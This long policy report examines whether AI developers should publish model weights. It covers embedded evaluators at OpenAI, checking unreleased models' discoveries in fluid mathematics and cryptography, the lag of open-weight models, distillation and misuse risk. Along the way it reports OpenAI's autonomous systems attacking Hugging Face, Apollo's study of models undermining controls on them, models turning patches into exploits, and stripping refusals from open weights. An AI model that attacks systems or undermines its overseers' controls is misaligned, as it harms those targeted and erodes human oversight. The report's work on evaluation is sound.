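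Publishing a finished model's weights would not help outsiders check safety claims about what happens inside the company. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. To investigate such a case, outsiders need earlier versions of the model, training records and details of how the company monitors its systems.

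For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, got access to the participating companies' most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI, then decided which non-public information METR could publish.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 several AI companies said they would let outside evaluators work inside the companies. More than 100 researchers and others, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It set out five conditions for taking the evaluators' results seriously.

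OpenAI announced the first pilots on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations taking part were Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. The table compares the letter's conditions with the terms Transluce disclosed in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, except in the second row, which covers all four pilots.

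| Condition in the letter | Terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent and control their own reports | Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control, but OpenAI must approve its staff |
| The company admits several organizations with different expertise | Four organizations have different assignments |
| Evaluators publish their methods and findings, with limited and temporary redactions | OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
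| Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and a board committee |
| Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees | Transluce sees selected models, tests and records, and OpenAI decides whether it gets more |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objecting that no evaluator could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time.

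Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had limited the work to "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterization (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

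Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms and welcomes the pilots, but concludes that the pilots fall short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks more like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

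Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the evaluators are independent. Many rely on funders linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with AI risk, and many share staff and advisers. One METR board member, for example, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Evaluators with similar backgrounds may overlook the same problems, though such ties do not make a finding wrong. Researchers with other views could look for those problems if they had access to the model.

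OpenAI's most useful concession may be letting Apollo and Transluce explain publicly how the limits on their work affected their conclusions. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Readers will then know which questions remain open, even if they cannot see all the evidence. But they will not be able to repeat the tests on OpenAI's internal models, and the letter's signatories also want companies to give independent researchers wider access.

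## Must a model be released before its discoveries can be believed?

Outsiders can often check a discovery without using the model that made it, for example by verifying a proof or testing a drug in a trial. Whether they can do so depends on how much the developer publishes about the discovery itself. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced results from models that nobody outside the companies could use. What they published ranged from a proof that a computer can check, to a set of papers that experts can read, to a warning about internet encryption that did not include the method.

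### A proof that a computer can check

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves under pressure, friction and any outside force. There is a million-dollar prize for settling whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite, which mathematicians call blowup. OpenAI's proof of September 2026 shows that blowup can happen under a smooth outside force. The search for the proof used about 10,000 AI agents and lasted 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

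The Lean version of the proof begins with the theorem written in a formal language. Each later step has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and if Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts every step, the theorem holds.

Someone still has to read the theorem. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime above 2 is divisible by 7, because there are no such primes. A slip in the definition of a smooth flow could make a theorem about fluids just as empty. The theorem's exact conditions also matter. The official description of the prize problem, which Charles Fefferman wrote for the Clay Mathematics Institute, allows an outside force in a proof of blowup, so OpenAI's theorem answers it. But the theorem leaves open whether a fluid can blow up without such a force. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof that it can on 20 November, with heavy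 help from AI. The proof, which Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026), also has a version that a computer can check.

The Lean file for OpenAI's proof contains no history of the work. A reader cannot learn from it how much people did, for instance by picking the method, or how many other problems the model failed to solve. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they used 880,000 hours of agent time, but a reader cannot work out the price from that figure alone.

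The file also cannot show who deserves credit. Buckmaster told Live Science that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the announcement, and OpenAI says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

Publishing the weights would settle little of this. A scientist who had them could run the model on the same problem repeatedly to see how often it succeeded, though each attempt could take up to 880,000 agent-hours. That would be a fair test of the model's ability only if the copy dated from before September, because a later one may have been trained on the published proof. The test would not show what people at OpenAI had heard or typed that summer. For that, an investigator would need dated drafts, messages, the agents' logs and a record of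 the training data.

### Papers that experts can read

On 30 November Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new standards for protecting data from future quantum computers. The work came from unreleased Claude models, as Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*.

One common kind of lattice cryptography hides a secret in a large set of equations, each slightly wrong. If the equations were exact, school algebra would recover the secret. Cryptographers believe the small errors make the secret infeasible to recover, even for a quantum computer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has approved two such systems for general use, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both save space by using equations with a repeating pattern, which cryptographers call a structured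 lattice.

Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm that attacks some structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time, which means the work grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than it would for an exponential attack. The algorithm can still be slower at the sizes people use. Suppose, with invented figures, that an old attack on a problem of size n takes 2 to the power n/4 steps, and a new one takes 2 to the power (log₂ n)³. When n is 1,024, the old attack takes 2 to the power 256 steps and the new one takes 2 to the power 1,000.

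| Size of problem (n) | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2²⁵⁶ steps | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps |
| 16,384 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps | 2²⁷⁴⁴ steps |

The new attack is far worse at the smaller size and far better at the larger one, where neither could ever finish.

Anthropic had shared its results on 16 November with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a body of outside cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out on the same day as the papers. It concludes that breaking ML-KEM or ML-DSA this way would take vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already out of reach. CIRG expects improvements soon, but does not know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. It advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards, and NIST to approve more systems based on different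 mathematics. A day later, the security firm Trail of Bits published its own review, Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), which also found that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography.

The reviewers could judge the attack from the written argument, without Claude. Anthropic's negative results are harder to check. The company reported finding no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. CIRG treats these negative results, along with some supporting theory in the papers, as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are safe. Valsorda (2026), who maintains the cryptographic code of the programming language Go, was similarly reassured about ML-KEM and ML-DSA in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, since AI companies were evidently attacking them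 and this was the best they had found.

But how informative a failed search is depends on how thorough it was. To judge that, an outsider would need to know what the model tried and for how long, and would ideally rerun the search. Access to the model would help, although hosted access for a few cryptographers would probably be enough. Readers also have to trust that Anthropic published everything relevant. Within a week, the company confirmed that it was keeping other cryptographic findings secret, though it said these did not affect NIST's new standards.

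### A warning without a method

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about those findings. Over the previous few months, each company had discovered flaws in some of the cryptography used online while testing models it had not released. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they were there from the start. The companies say the flaws are unrelated to the lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public.

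The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They did not name an algorithm or say how much weaker it was or whether both had found the same flaw. They also refused to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, concludes that the flaws probably affect the older systems the post-quantum standards are meant to replace.

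The US government had already issued two notices on 2 December. The National Security Agency (NSA) signed one with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The other came from NSA (2026) alone.

| | Joint notice | NSA's own notice |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Industry and the public | Owners, operators and vendors of national security systems |
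| Threat | Not "immediate and widespread" | "Significant," together with quantum computing |
| Advice | Work together to upgrade quickly | "Immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography |

Both notices can be right. Valsorda suggests the attack may be barely practical, so few organizations could pay for it now. Anyone with secrets to keep for decades would still have reason to hurry, because the NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to decrypt later.

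At first, readers could not tell which discovery the agencies meant. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, wrote that it was unclear whether the warning referred to Anthropic's lattice papers. The companies ruled out those papers three days later.

### What people inferred

In its technical guidance, the NSA told operators to look for certain algorithms, including every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the private key is a large number k, and the public key is the point on the curve you get by adding a fixed point to itself k times. A computer can do this quickly, but recovering k from the public key should be infeasible. For a 256-bit curve, the best published attack using an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps.

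Valsorda inferred from that list that 256-bit curves, which protect much of the web's traffic, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought." The list did not include RSA, the other common system, and the guidance accepted larger versions of it as a stopgap. Valsorda also thought the attack must run on ordinary computers, because the agencies had not mentioned any advance in building quantum ones.

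This reading is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Garrett (2026) points out in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA usually recommends one algorithm from each family, so leaving one off its list does not mark it as insecure. Matishak and Martin add that the guidance does not call any of the listed algorithms broken, and that none of them had been approved for national security systems anyway.

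Rumors soon spread about what the companies had left out. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that the 256-bit curve P-256 was broken. Schneier warned that cryptographers may call a curve "broken" even when the attack is impractical. An attack that took 2¹¹⁰ steps would count because it would be about 260,000 times faster than the best published one, yet almost nobody could afford to run it. In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026) suspected that the NSA had known of the weakness for a decade, partly because it dropped P-256 from its approved list in 2015. That is a guess, and the agency could have had other reasons for dropping the curve.

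int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) collects many of these clues and admits that no public paper explains what has happened to P-256. It also quotes a report in The Information that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. Chen feared that a breakthrough could "melt the internet."

Because of these gaps, an administrator looking for a quick replacement for P-256 could not tell whether RSA was safe. The NSA accepted RSA as a temporary measure, but Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Prince wrote that Cloudflare had received a briefing but could not give all the details, in posts that Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm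 as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that other experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

### When checking a finding means repeating an attack

If the companies published the weights of these models, outsiders could ask a model for the weakness and confirm it, but criminals and foreign intelligence services could do the same and then exploit the weakness. Releasing the model would also be more dangerous than releasing the method, because a model that found one weakness may find others. Hosted access would carry some of the same risk unless the developer blocked such questions, which would also prevent anyone from using that access to check the finding.

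The problem will also take a long time to fix. A weakness in the mathematics requires every affected system to switch to a different algorithm, whereas software flaws like those that partners found through Project Glasswing usually need only a patch. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish changing their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many organizations will be slower. Even then, any old messages someone has recorded will remain exposed. This is a much stronger case for secrecy than OpenAI had with GPT-2 or DeepMind had with AlphaFold 3.

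This does not justify withholding everything, though. The companies could have named the affected algorithm and given a rough cost for the attack without explaining how it works. Rivals would have learned from official confirmation that a search was worth paying for, and from the cost how large an improvement to look for. But by 5 December attackers had already read the same clues as Valsorda, while defenders still did not know what to replace first. Naming the algorithm would probably have helped defenders more than attackers.

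### Whom the public has to trust

The secrecy leaves the public relying on two companies and a government. Soghoian finds this hard to accept because the NSA both breaks and protects codes, and many cryptographers distrust it. If the agency already knew of the weakness, it had left the public exposed. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, named no algorithm in its statement of 3 December and did not appear to address the private disclosures. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy.

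A developer gains from seeming to have a model powerful enough to worry the NSA, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November, according to a photo caption in ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). But inventing the weaknesses would have been reckless, since the government had received the details and Cloudflare had been briefed. UK officials also confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery, and Anthropic and OpenAI are now spending money to replace their own cryptography years earlier than planned. All this makes it likely that the weaknesses are real, but it is much weaker evidence of how serious they are.

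### Proving a finding without revealing it

Cryptographic tools could replace some of this trust. The simplest is a hash commitment. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string or make another file that produces the same string. A company could describe its method in a document, publish only the document's hash, and release the document itself years later. Anyone could then recompute the hash to confirm that the text had not changed.

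The company should add a long random string to the document before hashing it. Otherwise, if the document is a short sentence such as "P-256 is broken," anyone could guess it by hashing likely sentences until one matched.

A commitment proves that a document existed by a certain date, but not that its contents are true. A dishonest company could also publish hashes of several contradictory documents and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right. Commitments are more useful in disputes over credit. If Buckmaster and Alpöge had published the hash of a draft before September, they could have shown that they had their method by then, though not whether OpenAI had learned of it.

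A public challenge could show that an attack works. Cryptographers could use next week's lottery numbers to generate a public key on a 160-bit elliptic curve, so that nobody knew the matching private key. The best published attack would need about 2⁸⁰ steps, far more than anyone has publicly carried out on such a curve. If a company returned the private key within days, anyone could quickly verify it without learning the method. But the company would reveal which kind of cryptography it could attack, and success on a small curve might not carry over to a larger one.

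Zero-knowledge proofs can hide more. Shafi Goldwasser, whom Anthropic and OpenAI cite in their joint statement, introduced them with Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff in 1985. In one example, a red ball and a green ball look identical to a color-blind person, who hides them, either swaps them or leaves them alone, and then shows them again to a friend with normal sight. The friend can always tell whether the balls were swapped, while a bluffer would have to guess and would have about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the color-blind person is convinced that the balls differ but still does not know which one is red.

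Mathematicians have extended this idea to any statement with a proof that a computer can check efficiently. In principle, OpenAI could have shown that it had a Lean proof about fluid flow without revealing any of it. An AI company could likewise prove that a secret program recovers a private key within a stated number of steps. Producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the program, so the company might have to demonstrate the attack on a small key. Many attacks also rely on unproved assumptions that work in practice, and a formal proof cannot cover those.

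None of these tools can prove that the public faces no immediate threat. A company can prove that it has an attack of a certain speed, but not that nobody has a faster one. The best available evidence would come from independent cryptographers who had seen the method, tried to improve it and could report how far they got. Anthropic arranged a similar review for its lattice papers, and Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers on the secret findings and let them talk.

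The NSA, by contrast, may sharply restrict how AI companies use their models to study cryptography. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) attributes this to two unnamed sources. Soghoian, relying on a Reuters report of 6 December, says the agency has already halted the companies' work and proposed that any future work require security clearances and give it a "first look" at findings. Under such rules, the NSA could see results like the lattice papers before outside cryptographers did, and might press to keep them secret.

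## How long does withholding weights hold others back?

A common objection to withholding weights is that someone else will soon publish an equally capable model, so the developer gives up the benefits of release without protecting anyone. Whether this is true depends largely on the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates from 2026 range from about two to ten months, depending on the models and tests.

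### Matching benchmark scores

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models from different years using a single index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, it counts the days between the public's first access to a closed model with an equal or higher score and the release of the open model's weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier.

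| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag on that day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones show no steady trend. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), a company blog post from June, extended the trend on a single benchmark and predicted, half in jest, that the lag would reach zero around 3 December 2026. On 3 December, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind. Doubleword had warned against trusting one benchmark, and its average across 18 benchmarks stayed flat at just under five months. The research group Epoch AI measures the lag with its own index of general ability. Its page *Open-weight models* lists an average of about three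 months in October 2025, and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports four months for the first part of 2026.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag rose from 64 days on 4 November to 93 days on 3 December because a model falls another day behind each day. The figure drops only when someone publishes a better open-weight model, which is why Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes the gap as resetting with every release cycle.

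A short lag also doesn't mean the best closed model is only slightly better. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. By then Claude Fable 5 was already out, and it scored 60 on the index, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2.

### Testing hacking skill

A general score is a poor guide to any one danger, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in hacking alone. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. Eighteen of the tasks were within reach of someone with a technical background but little security experience, while eight called for an expert with at least ten years of it. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well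 as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran longer attacks on simulated company networks. One network has about 20 machines, and an attacker needs 32 steps to get through it. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it had only a few such networks. The networks also had no defenders.

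From both kinds of test, AISI concluded that the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The newer models were also cheaper to run. A full-length attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. So when an open-weight model catches up, the ability may become cheaper as well as easier to get.

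The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a similar result in its own tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's hacking skill as similar to that of Opus 4.6. It is less clear that the lag is still shrinking. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used Epoch AI's index of hacking skill and put GLM-5.3, the next model in the series, six to seven months behind. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the higher figure doesn't prove that the lag has grown.

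### Why the estimates differ

A model can be close behind in one ability and far behind in another. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure, but a joint test by the British and American institutes found it well below the newest closed models at hacking (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). The gap also varies within hacking. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at exploiting them. On ExploitBench, a test of how far a model gets in turning a flaw into a working attack, Zhipu's own figures were 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, as Baptista and Chen reported in August.

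Public tests also make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. A likely reason is that some developers train on the public questions or similar ones. CAISI's results for programming fit this pattern. On a well-known public benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On a private benchmark that CAISI wrote, they scored 42% and 61%. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at programming, but on CAISI's private benchmark it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

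The LessWrong analysis may overstate the lag on private tests, though, because testers often run Chinese models through other hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies' copies sometimes perform slightly worse than the originals.

Even a fair test may not show what people can do with a model. DeepSeek-R1 was only 130 days behind on Raschka's measure, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used it for economically valuable work. By contrast, they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success.

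Raschka and AISI both count from public releases, so neither can include models that labs keep private. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and OpenAI's fluid-flow proof came from an internal model well ahead of anything the company sold. Suppose a lab finishes a model 60 days before announcing it, and an equal open-weight model appears 64 days after the announcement. The measured lag would be 64 days, but the public would have waited 124 days for a downloadable model as good as the lab's.

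Developers of open-weight models also have them before anyone else does. Zhipu had GLM-5.3 for at least two weeks before it published the weights. A government that can pressure such a company might therefore get an equally capable model before the measured lag ends.

All these estimates measure how old closed models were when open-weight models matched them. A developer deciding whether to publish a new model's weights needs to know how long the model will stay ahead, which nobody can measure until someone catches up. A large jump in ability may take longer to match than a small one. In July, AISI warned that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

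Mythos Preview offers a partial answer, because a model with published weights came close to matching it at building exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) less than five months after its announcement. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, dates the announcement to 7 April, and Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights 143 days later. According to Blanco (2026), writing on the blog of the web host Donweb, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, agree that models with similar abilities "have now arrived." They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and had predicted this.

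### What shortens the lag

Rivals catch up sooner when they know how the original works. The students who built OpenGPT-2 and the teams that rebuilt AlphaFold 3 started from published descriptions. GPT-3 took longer to match, even though OpenAI described it in May 2020. Training it required roughly 100 times as much computation as training GPT-2, and OpenAI published no smaller versions for others to build on. Meta did not offer researchers a model of the same size, OPT-175B, until May 2022.

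The computing needed for a given ability also falls quickly. In Edwards and Emberson's data, xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴, less than a hundredth as many, and scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index (146 against 147). The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but only a very large overestimate would change the conclusion. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year earlier or less.

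Developers can sometimes skip the most expensive stage of training by reusing a base model. Zhipu built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of the improvement came from post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model to do particular tasks well (noze, *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks*, 2026). This post-training included practice at hacking in controlled environments. The two models launched only 59 days apart.

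A leak can end the lag at once. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. It offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. In Meta's tests, the version with 13 billion weights beat the much larger GPT-3 on most benchmarks. A week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but too many people already had them. About a week later, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that could run the smallest version on a laptop.

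Meta's screening of applicants had protected the weights for seven days. In July, Meta published a successor, Llama 2, which anyone could download under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

Someone who steals weights doesn't have to publish them. A government that secretly copied a model would have it immediately, while everyone else waited for an open-weight equivalent. None of the estimates of the lag would reflect this.

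### Distillation through hosted access

To distill a hosted model, a rival sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This is cheaper than discovering how to produce good answers, because the original developer has already paid for the experiments. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford spent less than $500 on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, then less than $100 training the smallest LLaMA model on them. The resulting model, Alpaca, learned to follow instructions, and in a small test people preferred its answers about as often as those of OpenAI's model. The researchers warned that Alpaca often stated falsehoods, and it could not have matched OpenAI's model on harder tasks.

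It is harder to establish how much Chinese developers owe to distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers suggested Zhipu distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Zhipu did not comment. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that Kimi K3's weak results at hacking support the charge. They might, because Anthropic's safeguards block many requests about hacking, so a rival copying its models' answers would learn little about it. But the results may also be weak because Moonshot put less effort into hacking than into programming.

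At least one case suggests that a distilled model can outperform its source. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes a private test in which models had to rediscover and exploit real security flaws, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6, the model it was allegedly distilled from, which was only about two months older. If the allegation is true, Zhipu must have added a good deal through its own training.

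A developer that keeps its weights private and sells hosted access may therefore be helping its rivals catch up. To make this harder, it can look for accounts that send huge numbers of similar questions, hide the model's reasoning, or admit only customers it knows. These measures inconvenience honest users, and a determined rival can spread its questions over many accounts. But publishing the weights would remove even these defenses, because anyone could then generate as many answers as they liked. The risk of distillation is therefore a reason to restrict hosted access further rather than to publish the weights.

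Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so Zhipu probably could not have distilled it directly. Zhipu still nearly matched it at building exploits in under five months. But this case doesn't show how much difference such restrictions make, because in June, two months before Zhipu launched GLM-5.3, Anthropic began selling Fable 5, a closely related model with more safeguards. Zhipu could have learned from Fable 5, or from none of Anthropic's models.

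### How long the protection lasts

Suppose a developer withholds a model's weights for D days after announcing it, and an equally capable open-weight model appears L days after the announcement. Withholding protects people for D or L days, whichever is shorter, or until the weights leak, if that happens sooner.

This illustration uses D = 180 and two values for L. The first is 64 days, the lag between Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The second is 150 days, or about five months, which is within AISI's range for hacking.

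| | L = 64 | L = 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Protected period | 64 days | 150 days |
| Further withholding after an equal model is out | 116 days | 30 days |

With the shorter lag, almost two-thirds of the delay protects nobody, although scientists and businesses still have to do without the weights.

Whether 64 days is long enough depends on what defenders have to do. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* looked at flaws that the US government had listed because attackers were already using them. Once a patch was available, organizations took about 55 days to fix half of these flaws, and about 8% were still open after a year. Organizations have been told to fix these flaws urgently, so less prominent ones may well take longer.

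A protected period of 64 days is only nine days longer than the 55 days organizations take to fix half of the flaws, and Verizon's count starts when the patch is ready. Someone has to find the flaw and write the patch first. If that takes 60 days, an invented but plausible figure, organizations will have fixed half of the flaws by day 115. With a lag of 64 days, an equal model appears four days after the patch is ready, when hardly anyone has installed the patch. With a lag of 150 days, organizations have had 90 days to install it, and well over half of the flaws should be fixed.

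Publishing a patch can put people who have not installed it at greater risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview built working exploits from eight of 18 recent Firefox security patches. Open-weight models can now do this too. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox fixes into exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. Defenders who find flaws during the protected period therefore need to get the patches installed before it ends.

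Developers sometimes choose to keep the protected period short. Zhipu waited only two weeks to release GLM-5.3's weights. When Lee and Barry published their estimate on 16 October, 49 days after that release, GLM-5.3 was still the best open-weight model at hacking on Epoch AI's index. Zhipu could therefore have waited at least seven weeks longer before a rival's release made waiting pointless.

### When others would have published anyway

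The argument that withholding weights is pointless is strongest when people can already download an equally capable model. Ergo is an example, at least for general ability. When Amazon published it, Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available for 27 days and had a higher score. Withholding Ergo would have kept little from anyone, unless Ergo had a dangerous skill that Kimi lacked.

Moonshot could not have made the same argument for Kimi K3.1 Pro. No other open-weight model had reached its score by 3 December. A rival may match it soon, but for now people can download a model this good only because Moonshot published one. Open-weight models were 64 days behind closed ones partly because of that decision. If the leading open-weight developers all waited another three months to release weights, the lag would grow by about that much.

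No developer can make the others wait, and a single company that publishes early ends the protection for everyone. A developer that expects this has reason to plan for a short L, but it shouldn't assume that L is zero, because rivals need time to build the model even if they intend to publish it immediately.

A short delay can be worthwhile if defenders have something specific to finish. In two months, the makers of a browser that updates itself can find serious flaws, fix them and get the fixes to most users. A hospital with old equipment may need a year. Replacing a weak encryption system takes even longer, so a delay of a few months would give defenders only a head start. If nobody uses the time to fix anything, even the full 150 days would only postpone the attacks.

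## How much misuse does publishing the weights add?

Withholding a model's weights prevents harm only if someone would have used them to do damage they could not have done another way. The amount of such damage varies greatly by threat. People have used open image models to make sexual abuse imagery on a large scale, while the evidence on biological weapons comes mostly from experiments.

### What the developer gives up

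A developer that hosts a model can monitor criminals' requests, ban their accounts and give its records to investigators. Saxe writes in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that these records probably kept many hackers away from the best models, because they could expose a hacker's methods and targets even after a successful attack.

Anyone with the weights can run the model on private hardware, where the developer cannot see requests or ban accounts. Someone with moderate technical skill can remove the model's trained refusals without making it much less capable. If harm follows, the developer cannot recall the copies. Saxe thought eight high-end NVIDIA chips could run Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in secret. He expected criminals to start selling access to such copies, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords.

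Each step in this argument is sound, but together they show only that the developer loses control of the model. Developers don't fully control hosted models either, since criminals get access through fake accounts and illegal resellers and sometimes write prompts that get around a model's safeguards. And many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which could watch for misuse. To know how much misuse publication adds, a developer has to compare the misuse of a model with published weights to the misuse that would happen if the model were only hosted.

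### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the harm that publishing weights adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. A model that repeats facts about a virus from Wikipedia adds little risk. A phishing email written by AI also adds little if existing spam filters catch it as easily as one written by a person.

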